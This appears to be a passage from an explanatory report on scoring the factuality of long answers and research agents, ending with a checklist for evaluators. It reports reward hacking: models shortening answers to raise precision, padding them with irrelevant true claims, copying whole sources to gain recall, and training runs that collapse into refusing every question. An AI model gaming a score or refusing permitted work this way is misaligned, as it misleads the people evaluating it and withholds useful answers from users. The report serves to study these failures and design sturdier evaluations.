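|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81% | 3.4% | 18.1% | −120 |
| With FLAME | 85% | 3.2% | 21.5% | −85 |
| With FactGRPO | 41% | 5.2% | 8.9% | −482 |
| With FAITH | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% | −902 |

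FactGRPO and FAITH have the highest accuracy but by far the lowest scores when errors lose points. FLAME got a larger share of its attempted answers right because it declined more questions, but it didn't get more right overall. A model that declined every question would score 0, which is higher than all four scores. The model tested here can answer very few of the questions correctly, and the prompts did not mention a penalty.

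The same kind of penalty can apply to each statement in a long answer. The model would gain a point for every distinct valid statement and lose t/(1 − t) points for every wrong one. It would do best to include every statement with a probability above t, however long the answer became. Leaving out a well-founded statement would forfeit a point, whereas precision doesn't penalise omissions. The rule needs a limit on what counts as valid, or a model could collect points for true but trivial statements.

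### How models exploit a score

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) first used reinforcement learning to reward a model only for the precision of its long answers, and it learned to write much shorter and less detailed ones. An answer that states one fact correctly has a precision of 100%, the same as an answer that states 50 correctly, and is much easier to write. Training on preference pairs has the same problem, because the more accurate response tends to be shorter. Chen and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 10%.

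Rewarding detail as well left another loophole. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article in response to every question. The final reward therefore has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

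Here T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web searches support. W is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights on detail and relevance are λ and μ.

The second term lets less certain claims raise the expected reward. Suppose an answer has 19 claims, of which 16 are supported, so the first term is 0.8. With λ at 0 and W unchanged, another claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being supported is above 80%. Raising λ to 1, with natural logarithms, lowers that threshold to about 36%. Because of the logarithm, each extra supported claim adds less reward than the one before, which limits the incentive to keep lengthening the answer.

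Chen and colleagues report that their model's precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points on six benchmarks. Its answers also contained 23% more correct facts, and a judge model chose them over the original model's answers more than half the time. If these gains hold up, training can improve precision and detail together.

Amatya and colleagues tested this method, under the name FactGRPO, in their October 2026 comparison and could not reproduce the gains. In their run of the original set-up, precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. However, they used a tenth of the published amount of training, so their result is weak evidence about the full method.

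They also object that the relevance term contributes too little, so adding true but irrelevant claims to an answer raises the reward. About 36% of the FactGRPO model's biographies contained such filler. But the figure was between 36% and 46% for all the methods that produced long answers, so training on this reward does not seem to have led to more filler than the alternatives. A longer run might still do so, because filler raises the reward.

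None of the five methods significantly improved on the untrained model in the common tests, apart from a small gain for FactGRPO and a misleading one for FAITH's very short answers. Evaluation choices often affected the scores more than the methods did. The most extreme example is FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact, which was 0.101 when responses without claims counted as zero and 0.781 when the graders left them out. The ratio of these figures implies that only about 13% of the responses contained any claims. Counting empty answers as fully precise, because they contain no errors, would give 0.97. The measured recall of 0.6% makes it clear that the answers contained almost nothing.

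When the graders checked claims in biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote at length, and their ranking changed. Recall was measured against a target number of claims, K, set from the median of a group of models. The combined score has the same form as F1, with K in place of the number of valid points, and changing which models were in the group moved it by more than 0.1 for identical responses. Once an answer has K supported claims, further ones do not raise its recall, however important they are.

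Rewards for abstaining can also fail, by teaching a model to refuse everything. Another of the five methods, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for an error, so answering scores better on average than declining only when p is above two-thirds. A model that is right 30% of the time would average −0.1 points if it answered everything and 1 if it declined everything. In the reproduction, training runs that skipped an initial stage of supervised examples, or used the published code's learning rate, ended with the model refusing to answer. Once a model always refuses, it produces no correct answers for the training to reinforce.

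Recall can be gamed in the opposite way, by reporting everything. *DRBench* (2025), which is separate from *DRBench Pro*, gives research agents 100 business questions and hides the relevant facts among a fictional company's files, emails and chats. An agent could achieve full recall by copying all the files into its report, so the judge reads only the first k points, where k is the number of facts on the reference list plus five. *DRBench* admits that this limit may seem arbitrary but says it was essential to stop agents from copying large parts of the files.

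The average question has about 11 facts, so the judge usually reads 16 points. The cap encourages an agent to put its best points first, but it doesn't discourage guessing within the limit. An agent that maximised recall would fill all 16 places, even if the last few points were very unlikely to match. The developers acknowledge that the cap also limits how well they can measure useful findings that aren't on the list.

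*DRBench* measures precision separately, by counting how many planted irrelevant facts a report avoids. This penalises a report that copies everything, but an empty report would get a perfect score. The measure also hardly distinguishes between agents, because they rarely include the planted facts. An agent based on GPT-4o avoided 96% of them and found 16% of the relevant facts, while the same agent with GPT-5 avoided 93% and found 37%.

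### Judges and equally good answers

Many open-ended tasks have no reference set, so developers use a model to judge the answers. The judge should give equally good answers about the same score. To test this in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended questions, and 25 human comparisons for each of 500 pairs of responses. They compared the average human judgements with three kinds of automated score: the probability that each of 56 language models gave to a response, the scores of six reward models, and the ratings of four judge models.

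All three kinds of automated judge agreed less with human raters when the responses were similar in quality or when the raters disagreed with one another. Jiang and colleagues conclude that automated judges give different scores to equally good answers, and that training on these scores therefore favours some good answers over others.

Part of this drop would occur even with a perfect judge. Suppose individual ratings of a response have a standard deviation of 1 point, so that an average of 25 ratings has an error of about 0.2. If the true quality of the responses varies by 0.5 points, a perfect judge's scores would have a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages. If the researchers keep only responses of similar quality, so that true quality varies by just 0.1 points, the correlation would be expected to reach only about 0.45, because the remaining differences between the human averages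 are mostly noise. Disagreement among raters has a similar effect because it makes each average less certain. A fairer test would use half of the raters to predict the other half's average on the same responses, and then check whether the automated judges predict it less accurately.

Whatever the correlation, reinforcement learning can magnify even a small gap between the scores of two equally good answers. A developer can measure such gaps by scoring pairs of answers that people like equally. Treating gaps of that size as ties would keep training from favouring one answer over the other.

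### A checklist for evaluating open-ended work

1. **Set the penalty for an error from its likely cost, and state it in the prompt.** The prompt should also say how long the answer may be and whether the reader wants a standard answer or a survey.
2. **Score some deliberately bad answers first.** Try an empty answer, a single safe statement, a long list of guesses, a copy of all the source documents and an accurate article on another subject. If any of them beats a good human answer, the score needs changing.
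3. **Fix the reference set and the counting rules before seeing any results.** These rules include how to count an empty answer and what number of facts earns full recall. Neither should depend on the models in the test.
4. **Give credit only for different points that help to answer the question.** If a model filters out irrelevant claims, a person should check some of those it removes. In an audit by Amatya and colleagues, such a filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.
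5. **Report precision and recall separately.** Add the number of statements per answer and the share of prompts that the model declined.
6. **Grade a sample again with a different judge and different evidence.** If the ranking of the models changes, the differences between them are too small to rely on.
7. **Check the judge on answers that people like equally.** Use enough raters to tell a real difference in quality from noise.
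8. **Run each prompt many times if many people will ask it.** Count the different valid points across all the answers.
9. **For an agent, grade the search as well as the report.** Record which directions it tried, how much data it used to test each one, and what it found but left out.
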